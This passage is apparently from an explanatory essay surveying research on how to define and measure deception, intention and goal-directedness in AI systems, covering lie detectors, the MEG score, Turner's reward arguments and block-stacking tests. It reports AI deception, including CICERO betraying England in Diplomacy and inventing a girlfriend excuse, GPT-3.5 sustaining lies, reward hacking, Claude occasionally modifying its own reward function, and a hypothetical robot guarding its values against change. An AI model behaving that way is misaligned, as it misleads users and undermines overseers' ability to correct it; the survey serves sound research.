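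In their last example, GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition has the strange implication that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him how to make C-4.

Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. This resembles a well-known philosophical case in which a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognized the instructions from the start, and the mention of C-4 may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In that case, the translation might have been intentional.

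A control like the apple would help here. The user could mention C-4 without claiming to know how to make it, perhaps by saying that he had found the text in a book about C-4. If GPT-4 also refused that request, the refusal would not depend on what the user already knew. The second explanation would still be a problem for the theorem, which compares the system's choices under a single utility function. If a word in the prompt can change the model's goal, the model may not have the same utility function in both conversations.

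### A bluff in a war game

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition in which one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. Belief is also defined by behavior, so an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

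They illustrate this with a game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets a utility of 2 for not being attacked and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

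In the equilibrium they study, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, since a retreat prompts an attack. Averaged over both types, always defending yields 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, while the honest policy of retreating when weak yields 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the target were guaranteed not to attack, the honest policy would yield 3. The signaller therefore defends to prevent an attack. When it is weak, the target acts as though the signaller were strong, and the signaller knows this is false, so all three conditions hold.

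If the signaller instead gets a utility of 1 for defending and 0 for retreating, whatever the target does, it still always defends, and the target still draws the same false conclusion about a weak signaller. But guaranteeing that there will be no attack no longer gives the signaller a reason to retreat, so it doesn't intentionally cause the target's decision and, by this definition, doesn't deceive the target. The definition of deception has this problem because it relies on the definition of intention. Two signallers that send the same signals and cause the same false beliefs can differ in whether they deceive, depending on which utility function the analyst gives them.

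In this game the analyst knows the utility function because the researchers wrote it. Sahbane and colleagues use that knowledge to build a "shield", a program that checks each candidate policy for deception during training and rejects the deceptive ones. They compare it with a second method, which removes the signaller's influence on the target from the training objective. Both methods produced honest signallers in the war game, while training without either produced the bluff. In another game, where the signaller could gain only by influencing the target, the second method left it with nothing to learn, but the shield still produced the best honest policy. The shield checks every possible setting of the game, which is feasible only because the games are tiny. To apply it to a language model, someone would first have to specify the model's utility function.

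### Definitions that leave out intent

Other researchers avoid the problem by defining lying or deception without reference to intent. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) count a model's answer as a lie if it is false and the model "knows" the true answer. They check that the model knows the answer by asking each question in an ordinary way and keeping only those it gets right. They note that some definitions of lying also require an intention to deceive, but say that "intention" isn't clearly defined for language models.

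This let researchers collect lies in large numbers. Pacchiardi and colleagues instructed some models to lie and fine-tuned others to do so, then trained a simple classifier to detect lies from a model's answers to a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions. Although the classifier was trained only on lies that GPT-3.5 told on instruction, it also worked on other models and on lies that a model told in a role-played sale. GPT-3.5 maintained its lies in more than 80 percent of cases when asked follow-up questions, without being told to.

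The definition separates lies from errors due to ignorance, but it still counts some other mistakes as lies. A model that answers a plain question correctly but gets it wrong after twenty pages of confusing text meets both conditions, even if the text merely caused a mistake. The definition also misses deception by true statements. For example, someone selling a car that has never been driven can truthfully say that no driver has ever complained about it. The three conditions used by Sahbane and colleagues could cover this case because they concern what the listener comes to believe and why the speaker spoke.

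Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth". They say a system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals. Because they are concerned with risk, they focus on whether people would call the same pattern of behavior deceptive in a human.

One of Park and colleagues' main examples is CICERO, a program Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England felt safe, CICERO told Germany they could attack. In another game, it explained a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues think such behavior is so closely connected to what the systems were trained to achieve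 that the false beliefs it causes are not a coincidence.

Park and colleagues' definition of deception still refers to the pursuit of an outcome, but almost any outcome qualifies, so it assumes much less than a utility function does. They count imitating text as an outcome other than the truth, so their examples of deception include both CICERO and a model that repeats the common myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Pacchiardi and colleagues wouldn't call repeating the myth a lie unless the model could be shown to "know" the truth.

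A regulator may reasonably group these cases together, since users end up misinformed either way, but doing so makes it harder to predict whether a fix will work. If a model is copying a myth, correcting the training text should help. If it says false things because they help it win an alliance, blocking one falsehood gives it a reason to find another. To test whether CICERO's promise to England was the second kind of falsehood, we could replay the game with England's fleet already committed elsewhere and see whether CICERO still makes the promise. Park and colleagues' definition doesn't require such a test of intention.

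### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether a definition of deception should include intent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes formally defining intention as an open problem, and quotes a textbook on multiagent systems that calls attempting it "the road to hell". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which criticizes research on AI "scheming", includes intent, describing deception as one agent's attempt to mislead another with untrue information.

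*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intention, under which an agent acts with the intention of bringing about a result if it wants the result, believes that the action might produce it, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, so it might cover a system that has learned which actions earn reward without learning what those actions lead to. The paper suggests that an agent rewarded for a result could be said to want it, but concedes that "belief" may be the wrong word for what such a system has learned. The suggestion about wanting is also doubtful because, as with the two booking networks, a trained network need not represent its reward.

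*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the definition from Ward and colleagues but looks for intent in a system's design. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This suits the paper's subject, systems that people deliberately train to deceive, and an auditor could check for intent using design documents. But it attributes the intention to the designers rather than the system. If a network learned to mislead people without anyone wanting it to, its design might show no intent to deceive.

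The survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of deception on the study of animal signals rather than on intent. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that doesn't match the signaller's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and the action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain in utility. The survey uses three signs to distinguish deception from accidental error: the signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the signaller grows, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does.

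A biologist who studies a bird's false alarm calls can measure the benefit in food or surviving offspring. It is less clear what counts as a benefit to a language model. Chen and colleagues mention continued use and positive evaluations, but a company may want its model to stay in use even if the model has no such aim. Their definition no longer requires an intention, but the analyst must still decide what the system gains, which is much the same choice as picking a utility function. Their first sign does make that choice testable. If a false statement is no more common when it brings more positive evaluations, then positive evaluations probably don't sustain it.

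Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, try to detect deception when nothing in the prompt encourages it. They give a language model a list of invented people and who can contact whom, then ask whether one person can reach another. An unbroken chain connects the two in only some of the questions. They argue that a model whose only objective is to answer correctly should do equally well on questions of equal difficulty, so a consistent bias in one direction reveals a hidden objective. They call their measure of this bias the Deceptive Intention Score.

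Suppose a model correctly answers 90 percent of the questions with a complete chain and 60 percent of those with a break. Its score is the logarithm of 0.9/0.6, or about 0.41, where 0 would mean no bias. Wu and colleagues also ask each question in reverse, which cancels out any general preference for saying "yes". A separate Deceptive Behavior Score measures how often a model gets a long question wrong but answers a shorter question about the same facts correctly. Wu and colleagues tested 16 leading models, and for most of them both scores rose as the questions got harder.

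Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score is enough alone. A high intention score could come from a systematic hallucination, and a high behavior score from guessing on questions that are too hard. They regard high values on both as strong evidence of deception, but a model could score high on both without any wish to mislead. Suppose it loses track of long chains and defaults to answering that they are complete. It will do better on complete chains than on broken ones, which gives it a high intention score. It will also miss the break in a long chain but detect it in a short one, which gives it a high behavior score. Both scores will rise with difficulty. It is also unclear what the model would gain by convincing a researcher that two invented people can reach each other.

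### Can a system fail the test?

The objection that these definitions presuppose goals is right about some of them. Wu and colleagues treat systematic bias as sufficient evidence of a hidden goal, without testing whether the model has preferences about outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner openly require a utility function to define intention. They wanted to analyze judgments of moral responsibility, and for that purpose it is reasonable to start with an agent whose preferences we already know.

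The behavioral definition has an advantage over Shah's fitted function because a system can fail its test, whereas no behavior could count against the fitted function. The CoinRun agent failed the test when it ran past the coin, which corrected a natural mistake about what it had learned. The claim that a recommender shows addictive content to increase watch time implies that it should stop when the content no longer has that effect. If it doesn't stop, and there is good evidence that it knows the effect is gone, the claim is false.

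Passing the test shows that an outcome affects the system's choice in the cases tested. To call this an intention under the subjective definition, we must also assume that the system is close to robustly optimal. Ward and colleagues say that GPT-4 arguably came close, since it adapts to a wide range of tasks, but they conclude that it is unclear how far the assumption holds for language models. Their C-4 example is a reason for doubt, since one added sentence may have changed the model's understanding or its priorities.

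Passing is also weak evidence of a fixed terminal goal. A system may intend an outcome only as a means to something else, as with "monkey", or only in one setting. GPT-4 tried to make the user say "banana" because the prompt told it to, and without that instruction it would have had no reason to.

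## Measuring goal-directedness from behavior

Ward and colleagues' behavioral test of intention suits systems that a utility-maximizing model fits well. Several researchers have tried to measure this fit using only a system's behavior.

Most proposals for measuring goal-directedness from behavior draw on Dennett, who distinguished different ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and our knowledge of how the thing is built. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, suppose it has certain beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

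Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate this with a stone, a thermostat and a program that plays Go. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's path directly, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would still leave us to explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in DeepMind's AlphaGo plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

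On this view, having a goal is a matter of degree, and we can measure it by how much better we predict a system when we assume it has a goal than when we don't. To calculate this, we have to choose a description without a goal to compare against and a way to score predictions.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, a rule leads directly from its inputs to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually, though not always, takes the best action for reaching it. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

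P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed actions under the agent hypothesis, averaged over all the goals considered, and D is the probability of the same actions averaged over the device rules.

In the general version of the method, a goal or rule that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ. A goal that needs 30 more bits than another therefore starts with about a billionth of the other's weight. Shah's trivial utility function contains the system's whole policy, and a device that simply follows that policy has a description that is not much longer. Under this weighting, the trivial function therefore can't make the agent hypothesis much more probable than the device hypothesis.

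The penalty also creates a difficulty in the other direction, because a device description can contain a planner. "Work out the quickest way to the exit and take it" is, after all, a rule from inputs to outputs. However long we watch, the advantage of calling the system an agent can therefore never exceed the penalty for describing that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for its planning, so almost anything might then look like an agent, and they propose doubling the penalty on the length of goals to correct for this. The result can thus depend on how the modeler sets the penalties.

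The experiment used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. If the triangle is a device, it chooses its next move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. If it is an agent, it wants to reach one of the four balloons, and all four goals have equal weight. In this experiment, the short list of goals excludes contrived ones, and the penalty on complexity plays no part. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the triangle's moves, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

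| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct trip to the magenta balloon favors the agent hypothesis by more than 900 to 1. The slow trip to the blue balloon also favors it, because a system that only reacts to what is in front of it would be unlikely to reach a balloon so hard to get to. Neither hypothesis predicts the random walk well, but it still gets a 92 percent probability of being a device because the two probabilities have to add up to 1. One could also describe the triangle that turns at walls as wanting to avoid them, but avoiding walls wasn't on the list of goals.

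In another run, the triangle set off toward one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. A model of the triangle as an agent with a fixed goal predicted this path worse than a model of it as a device, scoring 92.1 compared with 64.5 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues let the agent's goal change during the run, the agent model's score fell to 30.3. The triangle's behavior was therefore strong evidence that it was pursuing goals, but only on the assumption that its goal could change.

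### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for reducing the flow of water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out that a method that considers only what a system actually did could classify this rock as an agent. They also note that if a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behavior is already too short for mentioning a goal to shorten it. They instead define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

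The main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and steps left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips to the opposite side. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it steps right, and 0.3 if it steps left.

Suppose we put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it wants the cheese, it will start stepping left. It will also switch if we leave the cheese as it was originally but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it was trying to avoid. A mouse with a fixed habit of stepping right behaves identically in the original setup but doesn't switch in either case, so it fails the test. Shah's trivial function fits the twitching robot's behavior, but the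 robot fails too, because it would twitch the same way whatever its twitches did.

Kenton and colleagues also test which outcomes the mouse wants for their own sake. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. The mouse adapts to changes in the cheese's location even though nothing in the model depends on whether the mouse gets it, so they classify getting the cheese as the mouse's utility.

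Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision, a utility or a chance event depends on which variables the modeler includes. If the mouse wants the cheese only to feed its young, and the modeler left the young out, the method still labels the cheese as the utility, so a terminal goal in this sense may just be the last step that the modeler included.

The number of utility functions in a system can also depend on how closely we describe it. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, an actor that tries to choose whatever the critic rates highly and a critic that tries to predict accurately. A coarser model contains one agent that tries to get reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

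Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it will keep switching the heater on when the room is cold even if we alter the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually can't adapt once its parameters stop changing. A language model may be an exception, because people can tell it about a change without updating its parameters, as the user did when he told GPT-4 about the ambulance.

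Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and utility correctly, but only if each agent maximizes expected utility no matter what the experimenter changes. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find the decisions, but it may also report some that aren't there. To run it on a real system, researchers would need to be able to change how each variable works and ensure that the system could learn about the change.

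### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build on this work but replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They also object that the procedure's answer depends on which variables the modeler labels as mechanisms, even when the causal relationships are the same.

Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and moves toward it with probability 0.8. We want to know how goal-directed the mouse is with respect to a utility function that assigns 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

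We first need to know how a mouse with this utility function would behave. An incompetent agent can still have a goal, so we can't assume that the mouse always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, here from −1 to 1. For each level, they choose the most random policy that achieves it. For example, a mouse could average a utility of 0.6 by always succeeding when the cheese is on the left and succeeding 60 percent of the time when it is on the right. But a mouse that succeeds 80 percent of the time on both sides gets the same average and is more random, with an entropy of 0.50 compared with 0.34. They use the more random policy to avoid assuming anything about left and right beyond the utility function.

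The policies chosen in this way form the maximum-entropy policy set. When there is only one decision, each policy in the set has the form

probability of action d in situation s ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d in s).

The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses better actions. Our mouse moves toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and if β is large, it moves toward the cheese almost every time. If β is ln 2, or about 0.69, the probability is 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

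For a policy π and a utility function U, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | observations) − log(1/n_D) ) ],

where π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policy set, D ranges over the system's decisions, and n_D is the number of options at decision D. For each decision, we take the log of the probability that the model gave to the action the system took and subtract the log of the probability from a uniform guess. We add these differences up, average the total over the system's actual behavior, and keep the result for whichever model in the set predicts best.

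The best model of our mouse has β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a uniform guess. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always moves toward the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log probability is 0 and its score is 0.69 nats.

We can read the score as the average evidence per trial that the mouse is optimizing for the cheese rather than moving at random. Twenty trials with the first mouse typically give odds of about 47 to 1, and twenty with the optimal mouse give about a million to 1.

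The score can't be negative, and it can't exceed the sum of log n_D over all decisions, where n_D is the number of options at decision D. A system that acts uniformly at random scores 0, and one that follows a uniquely optimal policy gets the maximum. With ten yes-or-no decisions, the maximum is 6.9, so a score of 5 would be high for that task but low for one with a thousand decisions.

Doubling every utility or adding 100 to each leaves the score unchanged, as it should. If the utilities double, halving β gives the same policies. An earlier technique for inferring rewards keeps β fixed, so doubling the utilities would improve its average log probability for the optimal mouse from −0.13 to −0.02.

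A system also scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect. If utility depends only on tomorrow's weather, all policies have the same expected utility. The most random of them is the uniform policy, which predicts the system's actions no better than a uniform guess.

Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the utility function that rewards getting the cheese, because a model with a large negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues reply that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and a mouse that misses the cheese every time isn't missing it by chance. They add that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than random. Without that change, a system could score high for a utility function representing human welfare whether it promotes welfare or destroys it.

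### Choosing the variables

If we don't know the utility function, we can compute MEG for every function in some class and take the highest score. If utility could depend on the system's own actions, Shah's trivial function would give every deterministic policy the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues let utility depend only on other variables, such as the state of a grid. For the mouse, we might consider every utility function that depends only on whether it gets the cheese. Up to rescaling, there are only three: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers missing it, or doesn't care.

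They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces wouldn't be very informative, because the text is its action. A researcher would have to measure it toward something the text affects, such as whether a program runs or what a user does next.

Excluding actions may not be enough if the state contains a detailed record of them. If the state includes a clock, a utility function could reward being on each square at the exact time a wandering robot happened to visit it. The score may also be misleadingly low if the modeler leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't imply that a system isn't goal-directed.

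*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and proposes studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The methods discussed here are partly subjective. Orseau and colleagues, for example, call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge. But once a modeler has fixed the variables, the utility functions and the environment, the system's behavior determines the score, and other researchers can check whether the goal also predicts what the system does in other situations.

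A high score also doesn't distinguish a terminal goal from an instrumental one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome. Suppose a robot can affect next week's harvest only through how much water is in the tank tonight. Its score for the water will be at least as high as its score for the harvest. Researchers can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting a week, but a robot whose only goal is a full tank could get the same score for the water.

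### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a 4-by-10 grid where an agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes pushes the agent toward it. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They measured MEG for this reward function and for the best-fitting function they could find using a small neural network.

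In the first experiment, the agent took a set share of its actions at random and otherwise followed the best policy. As the random share rose from 10 to 50 percent, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2, and the score for the best-fitting function fell from 26.1 to 2.9. Both scores were close to 0 when 90 percent of actions were random.

The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising because the researchers had built the policy from the true reward. The kind of mistakes the agent made may explain it. Under the maximum-entropy model, an agent makes serious mistakes less often than harmless ones, but an agent that sometimes acts at random is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour. A different utility function, under which falling off is less bad, might predict those mistakes better. If so, the best-fitting function partly describes how the agent fails. Armstrong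 and Mindermann studied this confusion between goals and competence.

In the second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the goal area varied from one square to four. The score for the true reward was 37.8 with one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the score dropped overall because success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization when more policies succeed. The score for the best-fitting function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behavior resembled that of an agent rewarded only for reaching those squares.

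An agent that would accept any of the four squares might therefore take the same route as one that wanted only the nearest. Blocking the nearest square would distinguish them, but MEG predicts behavior only in the situations where researchers measured it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining MEG with changes to the environment like those Kenton and colleagues use. They also note that two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment. Calculating MEG requires running many policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

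### Counting rewards instead of fitting one

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a measure that is easier to compute. They imagine three ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random. Another picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The last does the same but gives significant reward in only some states or transitions, so that the agent may have to plan many steps ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is how likely it is under one method compared with a less goal-directed one:

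G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

If the two methods are equally common and a classifier gives a 90 percent probability that a policy came from a random reward, the policy's score is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The trivial fit has little effect on this measure, because a policy that is optimal only for rare, contrived reward functions will seldom come from a random one.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, and trained classifiers to recognize which policies were optimal for some reward. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state, and the second most useful was how many other states it could reach. Policies that the classifiers rated as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and could reach more states, as the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues predict for optimal policies.

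But a system can keep moving without having a goal. A classifier that relied only on constant movement would rate the triangle that ran in circles as goal-directed, whereas Orseau and colleagues' method confidently classified it as a device. The measure also depends on how the researchers sample the reward functions, much as the power-seeking theorems do. In a further experiment, Xu and Rivera tried to recognize language models trained with sparse feedback, but that classifier used the models' internal activations rather than their behavior.

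### Language models stacking blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, applied a purely behavioral test to language models. They argue that earlier measures confuse having a goal with being good at reaching it, so they ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result given the model's abilities − random result)

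In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task, then simulate how tall a tower it could build with that accuracy. The score is the model's actual improvement over random choice divided by the improvement it could have achieved. If random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the model could manage 17 cm, and it actually builds 16.5 cm, its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that measures inaccurately can still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its accuracy allows, while any model that does worse than random gets a negative score.

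Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation. Most models scored below 1 for goal-directedness. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. Most then arranged the blocks badly, which suggests their estimates were too rough for the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them. Telling models to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but they still didn't use their full abilities.

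The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks. The order was also similar when the researchers counted how many measurements each model took, and mostly similar when they made a tower collapse and checked whether the model rebuilt it. This suggests that the score captures something fairly stable about a model, at least within a simple world of blocks. The method assumes that a model tries harder on the short tests than on the longer tasks. If it held back effort on both, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and give it too high a score.

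The trivial fit isn't a problem here because the researchers decide in advance what counts as a good result, but this means they measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. If training has also given the model a tendency to finish quickly, it may stop measuring early, and the test would count this pursuit of a second goal as a lack of goal-directedness. Behavior on one task may not show whether the model has a second goal or lacks goal-directedness, which is one reason *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also examines a model's internal activations.

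## Heuristics and shards as a rival description, and experiments on trained networks

A language model that measures each block only once may just be following a rule like "measure, then build" rather than pursuing a second goal. Economists and psychologists have long described human decisions by such rules, and some AI researchers now describe trained networks similarly.

### Rules of thumb

In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one that has only the information and computing power available to real organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports that he objected to economists' shift in attention from how people reason to what they choose. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that expected-utility theory ignores the effort of thinking, so it requires someone betting on a distant digit of π to calculate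 that digit even if the prize isn't worth the effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues studied methods that take less effort, such as the Take-the-Best heuristic. Someone who uses it to guess which of two cities is larger checks the most reliable clue first, perhaps whether either city is a national capital, and stops at the first clue that tells them apart. Mathematicians can still represent this rule with numbers, but they have to give up the continuity axiom, because no amount of evidence from later clues can outweigh an earlier one.

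### How reward changes a network

Alex Turner's early theorems about power-seeking describe agents that maximize reward. He later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), published under his online name, TurnTrout, that training with reward doesn't generally produce such agents. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. A person who fit this definition would rather have the brain's reward signal without pizza than pizza without the signal. Turner's argument mainly concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust how likely a network is to take each action without giving it a model of its environment.

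A single update shows the idea. Suppose a robot decides whether to reach for something on the floor. Two features of the scene affect its decision, "trash in view" and "blue wall in view", and each has a weight that starts at 0. If z is the sum of the weights of the features present, the robot reaches with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), so at first it reaches half the time. In a blue room with trash on the floor, it happens to reach for the trash, and its trainer presses a button that delivers a reward of 1. A standard policy-gradient update then adds the following amount to the weight of each feature that was present:

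learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of the action taken).

With a learning rate of 1, both weights rise to 0.5. The next time there is trash in a blue room, z is 1 and the robot reaches with probability 0.73. In a white room with trash, the probability is 0.62. It is also 0.62 in a blue room with no trash, because the update strengthened the responses to the wall and the trash equally. If the trainer penalizes the robot for grabbing at nothing in blue rooms, the weight for the wall will fall.

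Reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The robot has no weight for "this will earn reward", so the update can't strengthen one. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", since that describes what the signal does to the network. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but corrected this a few months later because updates can also build new computations.

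Turner then asks why a robot sophisticated enough to understand the button would press it. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, but its present choices come from computations about trash. If it can foresee that it would stop putting trash away once it cared about the button, it has a reason to leave the button alone. This step relies on Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals, so it applies only to a robot that already has a goal and plans ahead. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarks that such a robot might still try to control the button, to stop anyone from changing its values.

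Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward, and some algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in realistic settings. In one such algorithm, a high reward in one place raises the estimated value of every place that leads to it, however far away. If a drug were extremely rewarding, an agent that followed this algorithm for long enough would cross the world to get it. But people can decline to try drugs, and a robot that tried every available action at least once would soon destroy itself.

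Another argument for expecting trained networks to optimize for reward is that training selects networks that earn high reward. Turner replies that natural selection favored genes that spread, yet people don't generally aim to spread their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always occurs with it. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favors seeking reward, the goal and red objects.

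The strength of this reply depends on how varied the training is. One critic points out that as networks train on more kinds of tasks, fewer things accompany reward in all of them. If a network must put away trash, solve mazes and write sonnets, computations about trash help with only one task, while an accurate estimate of what earns reward helps with all three. Turner acknowledges in his essay that broad training could strengthen reward-directed computations, but replies that it also favors networks that do the rewarded activities for other reasons. Rohin Shah has compared the view that networks maximize reward to Newtonian mechanics and Turner's view to general relativity, which would make the first view incomplete but often accurate enough to use.

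The choice of algorithm also matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, most obviously in systems that search through possible moves, such as AlphaZero. Turner doesn't expect even a system like this to become a reward optimizer if a learned network evaluates the positions, but he thinks whether it does probably depends on how much of its computation is search.

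Turner has since changed his mind about one part of the argument. In 2022 he reasoned that a network would know nothing about reward early in training, so it would have no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. But language models learn about reward from their training text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner says in a later essay that he had overlooked this, and he now considers reward optimization more likely. He also worries that models may learn from text that smart AI systems seek reward, and then seek it themselves.

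That essay separates two kinds of behavior that people call "reward hacking". A model that passes a set of tests by writing the expected answers into its program is exploiting a badly specified task. A reward optimizer would target the reward signal itself, for example by overwriting the function that calculates it. Turner thinks that the language models researchers had observed were almost always exploiting bad specifications. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step toward modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

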